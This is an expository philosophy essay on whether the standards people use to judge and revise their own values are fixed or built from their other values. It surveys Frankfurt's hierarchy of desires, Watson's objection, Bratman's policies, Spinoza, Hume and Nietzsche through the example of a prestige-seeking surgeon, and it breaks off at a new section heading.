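# Whether the standards we use to revise our values are fixed or made of our other values

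## What it is to judge and revise one's own values

People can judge and revise their own values. A man can love gambling and wish he did not, and a mother can decide that she has cared too much about a tidy house. Moral psychology, metaethics (the study of what evaluative claims are about) and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) all study this capacity. Writers in these fields disagree about what people judge their values by. Some think people have separate standards that stay fixed while their values change, while others think people have only their other ordinary values to judge with.

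Suppose a heart surgeon who prizes prestige has spent fifteen years choosing the rare operations that lead to conference talks and leaving the routine ones to colleagues. One week she hands a frightened patient to a junior doctor because a more unusual case will make a better paper, and afterwards she wishes that prestige mattered less to her. Her wish could come from her care for patients, from a rule she learned in training to distrust any choice that flatters her, or from her father's contempt for show-offs, which she may have absorbed. It could even come from her love of prestige, if she has noticed that colleagues most admire the surgeons who do not seem to seek admiration. She might describe the wish in the same way in all these cases, but different events would make her give it up, and she would have better reason to act on it in some cases than in others.

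### Values, desires and standards

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to *desire* something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning instead of action. Valuing something takes more than desiring it. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, even though he sees no good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson defines a person's *values* as the ends and principles that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as marks of a good and defensible life.

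We cannot tell from the content of a want which of the two it is. Watson points out that someone may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment or for pleasure. Similarly, the surgeon may want to run the transplant programme because it would save lives, because people would admire her, or both, and she may not know how much each reason matters to her.

"Value" is also commonly used to mean something worth valuing. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, tries to define this sense in terms of psychology. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In the surgeon's case, though, "her values" means the things she does value, whether or not they are worth valuing.

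A *final end* is something a person values for its own sake, even if they also value it as a means to something else. For example, a father might want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

A *first-order value* is a value or desire about something other than one's own values: prestige, a patient's recovery, a free weekend. The term covers both the squash player's urge and his considered ideals. A *higher-order attitude* is a desire, value or judgment about one's own desires or values, such as the surgeon's wish to care less about prestige. A *standard of revision* is whatever a person uses to decide which values to keep, drop or change. It may be an attitude, a rule, a procedure or a weighting.

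A wish about one's own values is different from the standard used to form it. The surgeon's wish is about her values, but the standard she relied on may have been her care for patients, which is first-order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes someone kept awake by a drunk in the street who wants to yell at him but also wants not to act on that desire. Typically the reason is ordinary, such as not wanting rocks thrown at the window. The desire about a desire then serves a first-order desire and gets its force from it. It may also come from an ideal of tolerance, in which case holding back is an instance of that ideal. Neither explanation requires or rules out a separate faculty of judgment.

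### Four things called "the meta-level"

People generally use the contrast between object level and meta level loosely. In *Object level and Meta level*, Langosco and plex place an argument for climate change on the object level if it is based on the greenhouse effect, and on the meta level if it is based on the agreement of scientists. This looseness causes trouble when people discuss values. *People mean different things when they say "values" (object vs meta values)* describes conversations in which one person counts only object-level preferences as values, the other also counts attitudes to how those preferences should evolve, and they talk past each other for a long time before they notice. Even among people who agree to discuss the meta level, the term has at least four meanings.

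Judging and revising one's own values often involves attitudes about one's own attitudes. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) used the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have or lack another desire, and he made a hierarchy of such desires central to being a person. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) discuss meta-preferences, such as those of people who notice sexist or racist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. They also treat the desire to have consistent ethical views as a preference of the third order or higher.

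A procedure for revising attitudes is something a person follows, and it need not be something she wants. The surgeon might wait a week before settling on any resolution, or talk it over with an old teacher. *Value systematization* describes a procedure in which people look for a few simple values to replace many untidy ones while trying to preserve what they already care about. It calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values". Someone could follow this procedure all her life without having any view about it.

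She may also have views about how a preference forms, as well as about which preference it is. Franklin and colleagues call these views "preference-change preferences". The surgeon might be glad to become less ambitious by thinking it through but appalled if subliminal suggestion made her so. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on the idea of values, describes a related notion called a process value, which is a value about which process a mind should use to decide something or to modify itself. Its example is the wish for parliamentary government. Someone with that wish thinks a parliament should settle the budget, but she need not have any opinion on the budget herself.

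"Meta-level" can also refer to aims that supposedly belong to agency itself. Some philosophers argue that anyone who acts, rather than merely twitching or drifting, thereby aims at something further, such as making sense of her own conduct. If so, the surgeon has a standard that she never chose and that does not depend on her caring about medicine or honour. She could not drop it and still act, much as nobody can ignore the rules of chess and still play chess.

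Finally, learning produces values without anyone's endorsement. A young child wants to be dry and fed, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. According to the theory of reward-based learning reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the child comes to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it understands the connection. The surgeon's desire for prestige may have started the same way, with praise that happened to come along with relief after examinations. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022) conjectures a less direct mechanism, in which people treat their own past behaviour as the work of a coherent agent, infer what that imaginary agent wanted, and adopt its goals. After fifteen years of spectacular operations, the surgeon might conclude that she must be someone who aims for the top, and then begin to aim for it in earnest.

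This machinery reshapes the surgeon's values all her life, but she does not use it to decide which of them to keep, so it is not a standard of revision. Some definitions blur this difference. *Ah Motiva 2* defines a metavalue as something that creates, destroys or otherwise modifies values, and read literally, that might include reward learning. The distinction matters because the brain's learning mechanisms may well work in much the same way from childhood to old age, which would not show whether a person's standards stay the same. Even if the surgeon deliberately used the machinery, say by rewarding herself for taking dull cases, her standard would be whatever persuaded her to do so. Strictly, "the meta-level" means all of a person's standards of revision, whatever they turn out to be made of.

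### Two questions and four combinations

The *fixed view* holds that at least some standards of revision are distinct from first-order values and do not change when those values do. The *composed view* holds that standards of revision are first-order values, or are formed from them, and can change with them.

The fixed and composed views are not simple opposites. The fixed view requires only one standard of the right kind, so it could be true of a surgeon who judges almost entirely from ordinary values, whereas the composed view has to account for every standard she has. Each view also combines a claim about what the standards are made of with a claim about whether they can change. Four such combinations are possible, and only two match the views as stated.

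| | Can change with first-order values | Does not change with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinct from first-order values** | The weight the surgeon gives to simplicity when she sorts out her values | An aim that she has merely because she acts at all, if there is one |
| **Made of first-order values** | Her care for patients, which leads her to condemn her ambition and which may fade | The whole web of ordinary human attitudes, each of them open to criticism |

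The top right cell is the fixed view and the bottom left is the composed view. On the composed view, if ten years in hospital management made the surgeon care less about patients, her objection to prestige would weaken too, and she would have no other basis for objecting.

The two criteria in the top left cell come from *Value systematization*. At thirty the surgeon wants one principle to cover work, money and family, and she will throw out any value that does not fit. By fifty she has come to value a quiet life, and she keeps several commitments without ranking them. Her criteria are about how to handle values, not about particular things in the world, so they seem distinct from her first-order values. Yet they changed because what she values changed. A defender of the composed view will suspect that the taste for simplicity was a first-order value from the start, perhaps a love of order.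 That may be right, but the defender would need to argue for it.

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962) is the best example for the bottom right cell. It concerns the attitudes through which people hold one another responsible, such as resentment and indignation. Strawson argues that there is endless room for criticism and change within the framework of these attitudes. The surgeon is furious with a colleague who operated badly, learns that the colleague had been given the wrong medication, and stops blaming him. But the framework as a whole comes with human society, and Strawson thinks it neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compares it to reasoning from past experience, where people can refine the rules but never chose the practice and could not give it up. The framework consists entirely of ordinary attitudes, yet rearranging them cannot remove it. Strawson was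 writing about responsibility, not values in general, and he grants that it is perhaps not inconceivable that the attitudes will one day disappear, so human nature rather than logic keeps the framework in place.

### Three senses of "stable"

That last qualification shows that "stable" can mean three different things. A standard may be *unrevisable in principle*, so that no experience or argument could lead its holder to give it up while she remained an agent at all. It may be *slow to change in fact*, lasting for decades though nothing guarantees that it will last. Or it may have *reflective stability*, which a set of values has when its holder, judging by those values and free to change them, would choose to keep them.

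A standard can have one of these properties without the others. Watson describes a person brought up to think that divorce is always to be avoided. His aversion is slow to change, persisting even though he does not approve of it and no longer sees any justification for staying in his marriage. Suppose instead that the surgeon resolves after a bad night to put patients first. Judged by its own standard, the resolution may be entirely right, yet tiredness and flattery may still wear it away within a month.

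Self-approval can also come easily, and passing a test one has set oneself is weak evidence of anything. If she asks only what will bring her the most prestige, she may well conclude that she should go on caring about prestige, since people who care about it work harder for it. If colleagues notice ambition and dislike it, the same test gives the opposite result.

A person can also keep a standard that no longer controls what they do. *Ah Motiva 2* imagines a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology. Power moves to whoever can use the technology, and the parliament loses control without changing any of its rules. The essay concludes that a process value is stable only if it can take in what is new. The surgeon could likewise keep a rule against choosing cases for the sake of publication, and then find that she was choosing them to get on television.

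A person's standards can be stable even if they are made of her first-order values. First-order values can last a lifetime; many doctors care about patients at seventy much as they did at twenty-five. A value can also give someone a reason to keep it, since a person who cares about patients has a reason to avoid becoming indifferent to them. And even if each value is open to change, the collection may persist, as a football club outlasts all its players. If her standards are made of first-order values, it follows only that nothing *outside* those values guarantees stability.

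The other inference is that because a standard is stable, it has authority, meaning that she ought to be guided by it. The aversion to divorce is again the counterexample. As Watson observes, such attitudes are expressed in evaluative language ("divorce is wicked") and bring guilt when people act against them, so they can be mistaken for judgments of value. But upbringing alone sustains them, and the person may reject them on reflection. The aversion would have no more authority if it were more durable, or even if he could never get rid of it, just as being unable to stop fearing spiders doesn't show that spiders are dangerous.

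Stability may still be some evidence that a judgment is a person's considered view. Watson notes that a strong desire can make a person judge its object worthwhile only while she craves it. If the surgeon's contempt for prestige appears only when a rival wins an award and is gone by the weekend, she has reason to doubt that it is her considered view. Stability isn't sufficient, though, since the aversion to divorce would also survive changes of mood.

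### Reflective equilibrium

Much of the philosophical writing on revising values uses the political philosopher John Rawls's term *reflective equilibrium*, which names both a process and the state in which it ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the process as the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles in the light of relevant arguments and theories. A person begins with considered judgments, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. The surgeon might begin with the judgment that she was wrong to hand over the frightened patient. She looks for a principle that would explain it, and tries "never let ambition affect the choice of cases". But that principle would also condemn the ambition that led her to master a difficult new operation, which she still thinks was good. She must either weaken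 the principle or change her mind about the operation, and her beliefs about how surgeons acquire skill will affect her choice. She is in equilibrium when her judgments, principles and background beliefs all fit together. Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", because a person may give up any of them if enough of her other convictions and beliefs conflict with it. He also allowed that there may be no single equilibrium for a person to find, and that where she ends up may depend on the course of her reflection, which is called *path-dependence*. If the surgeon had started from the operation she was proud of and considered the frightened patient later, she might have settled on a kinder view of ambition.

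## Whether desires about desires have special authority

When the surgeon looks for an equilibrium among her judgments and principles, any of them may give way to the others, and the process gives no kind of attitude authority over the rest. Her wish that prestige mattered less to her can seem to have such authority over her ambition, because the wish is about the ambition and not the reverse. Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account of the will is the best-known attempt to develop this idea into a theory. If it succeeds, some higher-order attitudes are distinct from first-order values and have authority over them. Defenders of the fixed view would still need a separate argument that these attitudes stay the same when first-order values change.

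### Frankfurt's hierarchy

Frankfurt places second-order desires, which are desires about desires, above first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug or perform an operation. He uses *will* to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, and a *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Watson gives the case of a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious what the craving is like, but who may not want it to lead him to take any. The surgeon has a second-order volition if she wants her concern for patients to decide which cases she takes. If she only wanted to find out how it feels not to care about awards, she would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

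Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt counts very young children as wantons, and thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary, extends the idea to single actions by saying that people act wantonly when the desire that moves them does not result from a second-order volition. The surgeon probably acts wantonly whenever she picks the more unusual case without thinking.

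Frankfurt's main examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he has a second-order volition: he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires prevails. The willing addict is happy for his craving to move him. Most people already think heroin is bad, so studies that use it as an example to test which desires people count as a person's own have to separate that opinion from the effect of second-order desires.

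The willing addict is the hardest of these cases to describe. Frankfurt holds that his will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, finds two ideas of freedom here. One requires that a person could have made a different desire his will, and the other requires only that he has the will he wants. A second-order volition controls a person's other desires under the first idea, but may merely agree with them under the second. A standard of revision must have some control over other desires. If the surgeon stopped chasing prestige only because middle age had made her tired of conferences, her wish to care less about prestige would have come true without revising anything.

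The word "higher" also has two senses. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, points out that a second-order desire is higher in that it is about another desire, but that Frankfurt also takes it to be higher in authority. A desire can be higher in one sense and not the other, just as a film review is about a film without having authority over it.

### Valuing as desiring to desire

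Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, he says, is to desire to desire it. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces this idea to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. Russell proposed to find the criterion of morality in the contrast between the desires we desire and the desires we dislike.

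Lewis uses desire in his definition to explain why people are moved by what they think good. As Pigden reconstructs the reasoning, people will have a motive to promote what they believe to be good if they desire what they desire to desire, which they do not always manage. The argument for using second-order desires is that people can have first-order desires for things they do not value. An addict who hates his craving desires the drug but does not value it. He desires to desire an ordinary sober life, and that seems to be what he values.

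Defining valuing as a third-order desire would go too far. If valuing is desiring to desire, a third-order desire is a desire to value something, and people can want to value things they do not yet value. A man who has no wish to enjoy opera might want to have that wish, for his wife's sake, in which case he wants to value opera but doesn't yet value it.

G. E. Moore objected that we can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. If "good" meant "what we desire ...", the question would be silly. Pigden thinks this argument is weaker than Moore supposed, because a correct definition need not be obvious to everyone who understands the words. He still counts it as evidence against the definition. He suggests it is at least conceivable that the end of the human race would be good from the point of view of the universe, although humans would not desire to desire it even under ideal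 conditions.

Moore's question also applies to a single person. Suppose the surgeon desires to desire obscurity because her father despised show-offs. On Lewis's definition, she values obscurity. But she can still ask whether she has any good reason to value it, and she can't settle that by appealing to her second-order desire, since that desire is what she is asking about. The desire is also plainly revisable, since it began with her father and she might lose it after a frank conversation with her brother about what their father was like.

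Higher-order attitudes can also take the form of preferences, which compare one thing with another. Watson mentions *Preferences among Preferences*, a 1974 article by the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, as drawing a distinction much like Frankfurt's and his own. Let R stand for taking the rare case, Q for taking the routine one, and ≻ for "ranks above" in the surgeon's preferences. She may have both of these preferences at once:

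R ≻ Q

(Q ≻ R) ≻ (R ≻ Q)

In words, she prefers the rare case but would prefer to be someone who preferred the routine one. These preferences do not contradict each other, because R ≻ Q is about operations and the longer formula is about states of her own mind, so consistency does not require her to change either. If the mismatch bothers her, she could remove it by learning to want the routine cases or by ceasing to mind that she doesn't. Anyone who thinks the preference about preferences should take priority is adding a rule to the formalism and has to defend that rule.

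### Watson's objection

Watson argued in 1975 that no such rule follows from the structure of a person's desires. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
2. Adding a desire to a conflict between desires adds one more contender.
3. So being of a higher order does not by itself give a desire any special place in the conflict.
4. A person may not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as a wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins, and the same can happen at every higher order.

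If all this is right, the hierarchy does not explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. Second-order desires can be quite ordinary, as in an example from *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (Stump 1988). Stump imagines that Verkhovensky, a character in Dostoevsky's *The Possessed*, wants to have a desire to gamble because it would make his friends like him. He also wants not to have that desire, because getting rid of it would win Mrs Stavrogin's admiration. He has both second-order desires because he wants people to think well of him.

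A defender of Frankfurt might resist the second step. The unwilling addict's second-order volition is about which of his conflicting desires should win, so it is not one more desire for or against the drug. But wanting a certain outcome doesn't by itself bring it about. If the volition affects what the addict does by adding its strength to one side, it is competing with his other desires after all, and if it has a *right* to settle the conflict, that right must come from something other than its being about the conflict.

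Watson shows only that being higher-order is not enough to give an attitude authority. Some higher-order attitudes may still have authority because of how people form them or the role they play in people's lives.

He also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes how people decide what to do. They usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and they often come to value options they had not previously desired. Their second-order volitions come after these judgments. The surgeon judges that the frightened patient needs someone experienced, which gives her reason both to operate on him herself and to want her desire to operate to prevail. She does have a second-order volition, but its authority comes from her judgment about the patient.

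Watson replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between two systems. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yields her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that actually move her. The two must overlap considerably, because we would doubt that someone held a value that never moved her. But they can differ, and when they do, her own will may be an obstacle to getting what she most values.

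Watson says that a person cannot coherently step back from her whole valuational system at once. She can disclaim an end only from the standpoint of other ends that she has not disclaimed, and the disclaimed end is then no longer part of the system. This gives values a security that second-order desires lack, since someone can have a second-order desire without caring whether it prevails, but she cannot judge that something is the thing to do without favoring it over the alternatives.

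Whenever the surgeon steps back from some of her ends, she judges them from the standpoint of others, but those others need not be the same each time. She might condemn her ambition because she cares about patients, and ten years later condemn her devotion to patients because it made her miss her daughter's childhood. Watson also allows that a person's standpoint may be indeterminate or contain conflicts that she cannot resolve. According to Stump, he later became dissatisfied with identifying the values that matter for free will so closely with a person's rational principles and ends.

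### The regress and the question of authority

Frankfurt's critics raise two objections that are easy to confuse. The *regress objection* is that if a first-order desire is the surgeon's own only because a second-order desire endorses it, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order endorsement, and so on without end. The *authority objection* is about why endorsement matters in the first place.

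A reply to either the regress objection or the authority objection may leave the other unanswered. Suppose human beings could not form third-order desires, just as they cannot memorize a hundred digits at a glance. There would be no regress, but second-order desires would have no more authority than before. Now suppose someone proved that an endorsing desire always outranks the desire it endorses. That would answer the authority objection but make the regress worse, because any endorsing desire could then be outranked by a higher one.

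Stump has a good reply to the regress objection. She thinks a person forms a second-order volition by reasoning, well or badly, that some first-order desire is good to pursue. To ask whether the second-order volition is good, the person has to go over the same reasoning again. Stump describes a man who grew up among Southern Baptists with a desire to avoid alcohol and a desire to keep that desire. He gives up the religion and joins a sailing club where people drink beer after races. He still feels guilty when he drinks, and he notices an old wish to have a will that refuses alcohol, so he forms a third-order desire to be rid of that wish. But this third-order desire only expresses his new conclusion that beer is harmless, which his feelings don't yet reflect. If he went back to his childhood faith, he would change his mind about beer and wouldn't need a fourth-order desire. Stump concludes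 that there are never more than two or three levels.

The levels collapse because the man asks the same question at each one, whether it is good to drink beer. His answer is a first-order judgment about beer. Stump means to rescue Frankfurt's account, but her reply to the regress fits Watson's claim that ordinary evaluations come first.

The philosopher Irving Thalberg asked why people should identify themselves with their higher-order volitions when their darker desires may be just as much a part of them. Stump replies that second-order desires matter because they express the intellect's reflection on the will, and that nobody could lose her reasoning faculty and remain a person. By "intellect" she means a capacity to work out reasons, including bad ones. This capacity may well last as long as the person does, but it doesn't provide a fixed standard for revising values. The surgeon might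 use the same intellect to reason her way into ambition at thirty and out of it at forty-five. The philosopher David Velleman looks for something more specific that every agent must have, a motive to act for reasons.

Part of the difficulty is that Frankfurt was asking which desires are a person's own, and a desire can be someone's own without deserving to prevail over her other desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, give the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk not to move her. The desire may still be so central to who she is that she would be disingenuous to disown it. They propose that an attitude is a person's own if it is *robust*, meaning that it tends to survive experience, new information and reflection, whether for good reasons or bad. Their example is a mother who is convinced that her son is a responsible supermarket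 employee and thinks that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian football. She would give up her opinion about the Swans if they played badly, but no evidence would change her mind about her son. Her belief about her son is more characteristic of her than her opinion about the Swans, but much less rational.

On this account the surgeon's ambition, after fifteen years, is more her own than a wish she formed last week. But to conclude from this that she should follow the ambition over the wish would be the same mistake as treating a long-standing prejudice as wisdom.

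### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt saw in 1971 that people could in theory go on forming desires of ever higher orders. He answered that a person can end the series without arbitrariness by identifying *decisively* with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further questions about them. Watson found this unhelpful, because such a commitment seems to be just a refusal to form desires of still higher orders. He added that if commitment is what matters, people can just as well commit to courses of action. The surgeon could commit to operating on the next patient who needs her, without thinking about her desires.

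Frankfurt later admitted his wording had been obscure. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared commitment to arithmetic, in an argument that both Rostbøll and Peeters reconstruct. Someone does a calculation, checks the answer and stops. She could keep checking forever, but her results agree and she believes any further accurate check would agree too. Stopping isn't arbitrary when there is no conflict and no doubt. This seems right as a reply to the regress objection.

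The comparison with arithmetic does less to answer the authority objection. Checking a sum is worthwhile because the correct total doesn't depend on anyone's decision to accept it. But Frankfurt says that the decision itself makes a desire fully the person's own. If the surgeon goes back over her resolution to care less about prestige, she needs something to check it against. If she checks it against her concern for patients, then that concern supports the resolution, and the resolution's position in a hierarchy adds nothing. If she has nothing to check it against, the comparison fails.

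A decision may also misrepresent the person who makes it. Peeters reports Velleman's argument about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. The man acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred, and Velleman suggests that trying to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that identifying with one desire does not hide the other in the unconscious, as repression does. That reply is fair, but it does not apply to Peeters's example of a student who is jealous of a rival's better grade. The student identifies with his desire to congratulate the rival, mainly because he does not want to look like a bad loser. The surgeon could likewise endorse modesty decisively, but mainly out of concern for reputation.

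A decisive commitment is therefore one more attitude the surgeon can revise. She might resolve without reservation to put patients first, then reconsider when her own health begins to fail.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt no longer relied on decisions. He said that a person is *wholehearted* when her higher-order volitions do not conflict, and ambivalent when they do. She must also be *satisfied* with the endorsing desire, which Rostbøll quotes him as calling "a matter of simply having no interest in making changes". This stops the regress because satisfaction is neither another desire nor a decision to leave things as they are, so it needs no endorsement of its own.

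Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now closely resembles the wanton. They differ in that the satisfied person has a second-order volition and the wanton, by definition, has none. But if satisfaction is merely something that happens to people, exhaustion or years of flattery could produce it just as careful thought could. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but is not sufficient, because we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

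Frankfurt may have stopped trying to explain authority. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, notes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis moved from the ownership of desires as a condition of moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness may well be good for people, but we don't think it makes a fanatic's cause any better.

Satisfaction does not provide a fixed level, because it depends on all of a person's attitudes together and ends when one of them starts to cause trouble. It is also weaker than reflective stability, since a satisfied person may never have considered whether she would choose to keep her values. The surgeon could be satisfied with her ambition for fifteen years and stop being satisfied the afternoon she hands over the frightened patient.

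### Bratman's policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman keeps the hierarchy but puts policies at the top instead of desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith consider his the most plausible version of the hierarchical account. A policy is a general intention applied on many occasions, like an intention never to lend money to relatives. Bratman's self-governing policies are about what to treat as a reason. On his account, a desire is the surgeon's own if she has a policy of treating it as providing reasons when she deliberates. She might adopt a policy of giving weight to her wish to help frightened patients and none to her wish to publish. She would still feel drawn to the unusual case, but she wouldn't count that as a reason when she drew up her operating list.

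Bratman has a better answer than Frankfurt to the charge that a second-order attitude is just one more desire competing with the rest. Unlike a wish, which can come and go without affecting anything else, a policy ties what the surgeon does this month to what she decided last spring, and it lets her trainees plan around the cases she will leave to them. Bratman thinks policies have authority because they organise a person's life over time in this way. Since that role does not depend on further endorsement, his account also avoids the regress.

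It provides a standard that changes slowly in practice rather than a fixed one, since people do abandon policies. The surgeon might keep hers for twenty years, then drop it within a month of taking over a department that will close unless it attracts attention.

A policy can also organise a person's life without having merit. Suppose that for fifteen years the surgeon had a policy of treating the chance of a publication as a strong reason to take a case. That policy shaped her career and probably her friendships. If policies get their authority from organising a life, her old policy has a lot of authority and her new one has hardly any. A defender could add that a policy loses its authority when it conflicts with another of the person's policies, but the new policy conflicts with the old one on the day she adopts it, so neither would have authority.

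A good policy can leave out much of what belongs to a person. Scanlon describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important but doesn't think of them when he makes plans with other people, so his policy is to make himself go back and consider them before he commits himself. His wife might appreciate the effort and still, quite reasonably, regret that he has to make it. Scanlon thinks it would be odd to say that the husband's spontaneous reactions do not fully belong to him, even though he governs himself by the policy.

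Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a further difficulty by asking whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it does not provide one. If she can, it is hard to see why the policy should give the desire any special standing. The surgeon, for example, might give weight to her wish to help frightened patients only because the hospital now measures patient satisfaction, while thinking that fear is no reason to prefer one case to another. If no one can combine the policy with that belief, then having the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire provides a reason. In that case the judgment gives the desire its standing, and Bratman had hoped to do without that judgment.

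Bratman's best response may be that policies guide us when our judgments don't settle what to do. Scanlon observes that a person may have good reason to pursue any of several careers, and that once she has chosen one, her choice affects what she has reason to do afterwards. She need not judge it better than the others. The surgeon might likewise judge that research and routine surgery are both worth a working life, and adopt a policy that favours one. But she would be choosing between options she already thought good enough. If she later dropped the policy because a patient had suffered under it, she would be relying on a judgment about the patient.

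## The view that one first-order value judges another

A surgeon who drops a policy because a patient suffered under it is judging the policy by something else she cares about. The strongest form of the composed view treats all self-criticism this way. On this view, a person condemns one of her desires because another of her desires conflicts with it, and if she lost that other desire, she would lose the objection too.

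The surgeon needs a standard for judging that she cares too much about prestige if she is to condemn her ambition. To act on that judgment, she also needs a motive strong enough to make her turn down the next rare case. An argument that ordinary desires supply the motive may not explain where the standard comes from.

### Spinoza and Hume

In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza argues that only a contrary and stronger emotion can restrain or destroy another. He thinks an emotion is the mental side of a bodily change that raises or lowers the body's power to act. The cause of that change keeps it going until a stronger bodily change opposes it, and the mental side of the stronger change is also an emotion.

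Spinoza thinks that to know something is good or bad is to be conscious of the pleasure or pain it gives us. This knowledge can restrain an emotion only because it is itself an emotion, not because it is true. He notes that even false news can rid people of a justified fear. The surgeon may therefore be right that she is neglecting her routine patients and still go on neglecting them. Spinoza would expect this, because he thinks desires for future goods are weaker than desires for present pleasures, and working on her next paper is a present pleasure. He quotes Ovid's line about approving the better path and following the worse.

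The proof relies on Spinoza's theory of mind and body, but its conclusion is plausible without the theory, since a judgment that left the surgeon completely unmoved would not lead her to operate. But the conclusion is about motives, and she might have worked out by reasoning that her routine patients matter as much as the unusual ones before she came to feel it. Spinoza thinks that some desires arise from understanding. In *The Power of Reason in Spinoza*, Lin points to Spinoza's promise to show how far reason can restrain the emotions, which matters because Spinoza identifies acting virtuously with acting rationally.

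Spinoza also thinks that everyone by nature strives to preserve their own being, and that no virtue comes before this striving. So he gives people a standard that lasts as long as they do, but that standard is an ordinary concern.

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume discusses the standard we use to judge our values. He argues that moral approval comes mainly from sympathy, through which other people's happiness pleases us. We approve of generosity because it makes people happy, and without sympathy we would not care about the happiness of strangers. When the moral sense reflects on itself, it approves of sympathy too, because sympathy does people good and anyone who considers those effects sympathetically will be pleased by them.

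Hume contrasts the view that moral approval comes from sympathy with the theory that it is an original instinct. If the surgeon approved of honesty by an instinct as basic as a dislike of snakes, she could defend honesty but would have no reason to be glad of the instinct. If her approval comes from sympathy, she can approve of honesty, of her sense that honesty is good, and of the source of that sense. Her moral sense is then reflectively stable, and she has used only sympathy to establish this.

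A malicious man could pass the same kind of test by noticing how much pain his malice causes and being delighted with it. Hume presents the passage as an appeal to his readers' affections, not as part of his proof, and says only that the moral sense gains "new force" from approving of its own origins.

Hume's better argument is about stability. Most human inventions go in and out of fashion, but Hume argues that the rules of justice last because people in all times and places have an interest in them. He asks whether original instincts could have made those rules any more stable. Standards made from people's ordinary interests may therefore last as long as human nature does.

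### Nietzsche's six methods

Friedrich Nietzsche's *Daybreak* (1881), which Project Gutenberg carries in English as *The Dawn of Day*, lists six ways to master a violent impulse. The surgeon could use any of them against her ambition:

1. She can avoid occasions for satisfying it, for longer and longer periods, by turning down invitations to speak.
2. She can confine it to fixed times, say one research case a month, so that it leaves her in peace between them.
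3. She can indulge it without limit until it disgusts her. Nietzsche warns that this usually ends badly, as for a rider who rides his horse to death and breaks his own neck.
4. She can associate it with something painful, such as the frightened patient's face, until the thought of an award hurts.
5. She can put her energy elsewhere, by taking on an exhausting task or by giving free rein to some other desire, such as a love of teaching.
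6. She can weaken her whole body and mind, as ascetics do, and weaken the ambition along with everything else.

Nietzsche thinks that the surgeon controls neither her will to fight the impulse, nor which method on this list she adopts, nor whether it succeeds. In his view, her intellect is only the "blind instrument" of a rival impulse, which might be a wish for rest, a fear of disgrace, or love. Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, quotes a similar remark from *Beyond Good and Evil* that a person's wish to master one emotion comes from one or more of her other emotions.

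The surgeon may not know which rival motive leads her to turn down invitations. It might be love for her patients, or a suspicion that people have begun to laugh at her. Nietzsche also describes how a desire can pass for a moral judgment. A new craving looks noble to us when it is opposed only by commonplace considerations or by people we do not respect. If the surgeon is bored with conferences, and a colleague she finds vulgar urges her to keep attending, she may mistake her boredom for humility.

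He adds that impulses grow or wither according to how much satisfaction a person's experiences happen to give them. Fifteen years of applause may have strengthened the surgeon's ambition, while hurried ward rounds did little for her sympathy. Luck then partly determines which of her values are strong enough to oppose the others at fifty, and her reflection is likely to be path-dependent.

Nietzsche offers acute observations but no systematic evidence. He also claims that the impulse behind a complaint must be at least as violent as the one it complains about. This seems too strong, because people often condemn cravings they regularly give in to. *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives* (2015) denies that he had anything like a coherent account of these impulses, which he calls drives. The composed view doesn't need one, since ordinary desires can motivate all six methods. But someone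 with a separate and fixed standard could use the same methods, so the list doesn't favor either view.

### How deliberation starts

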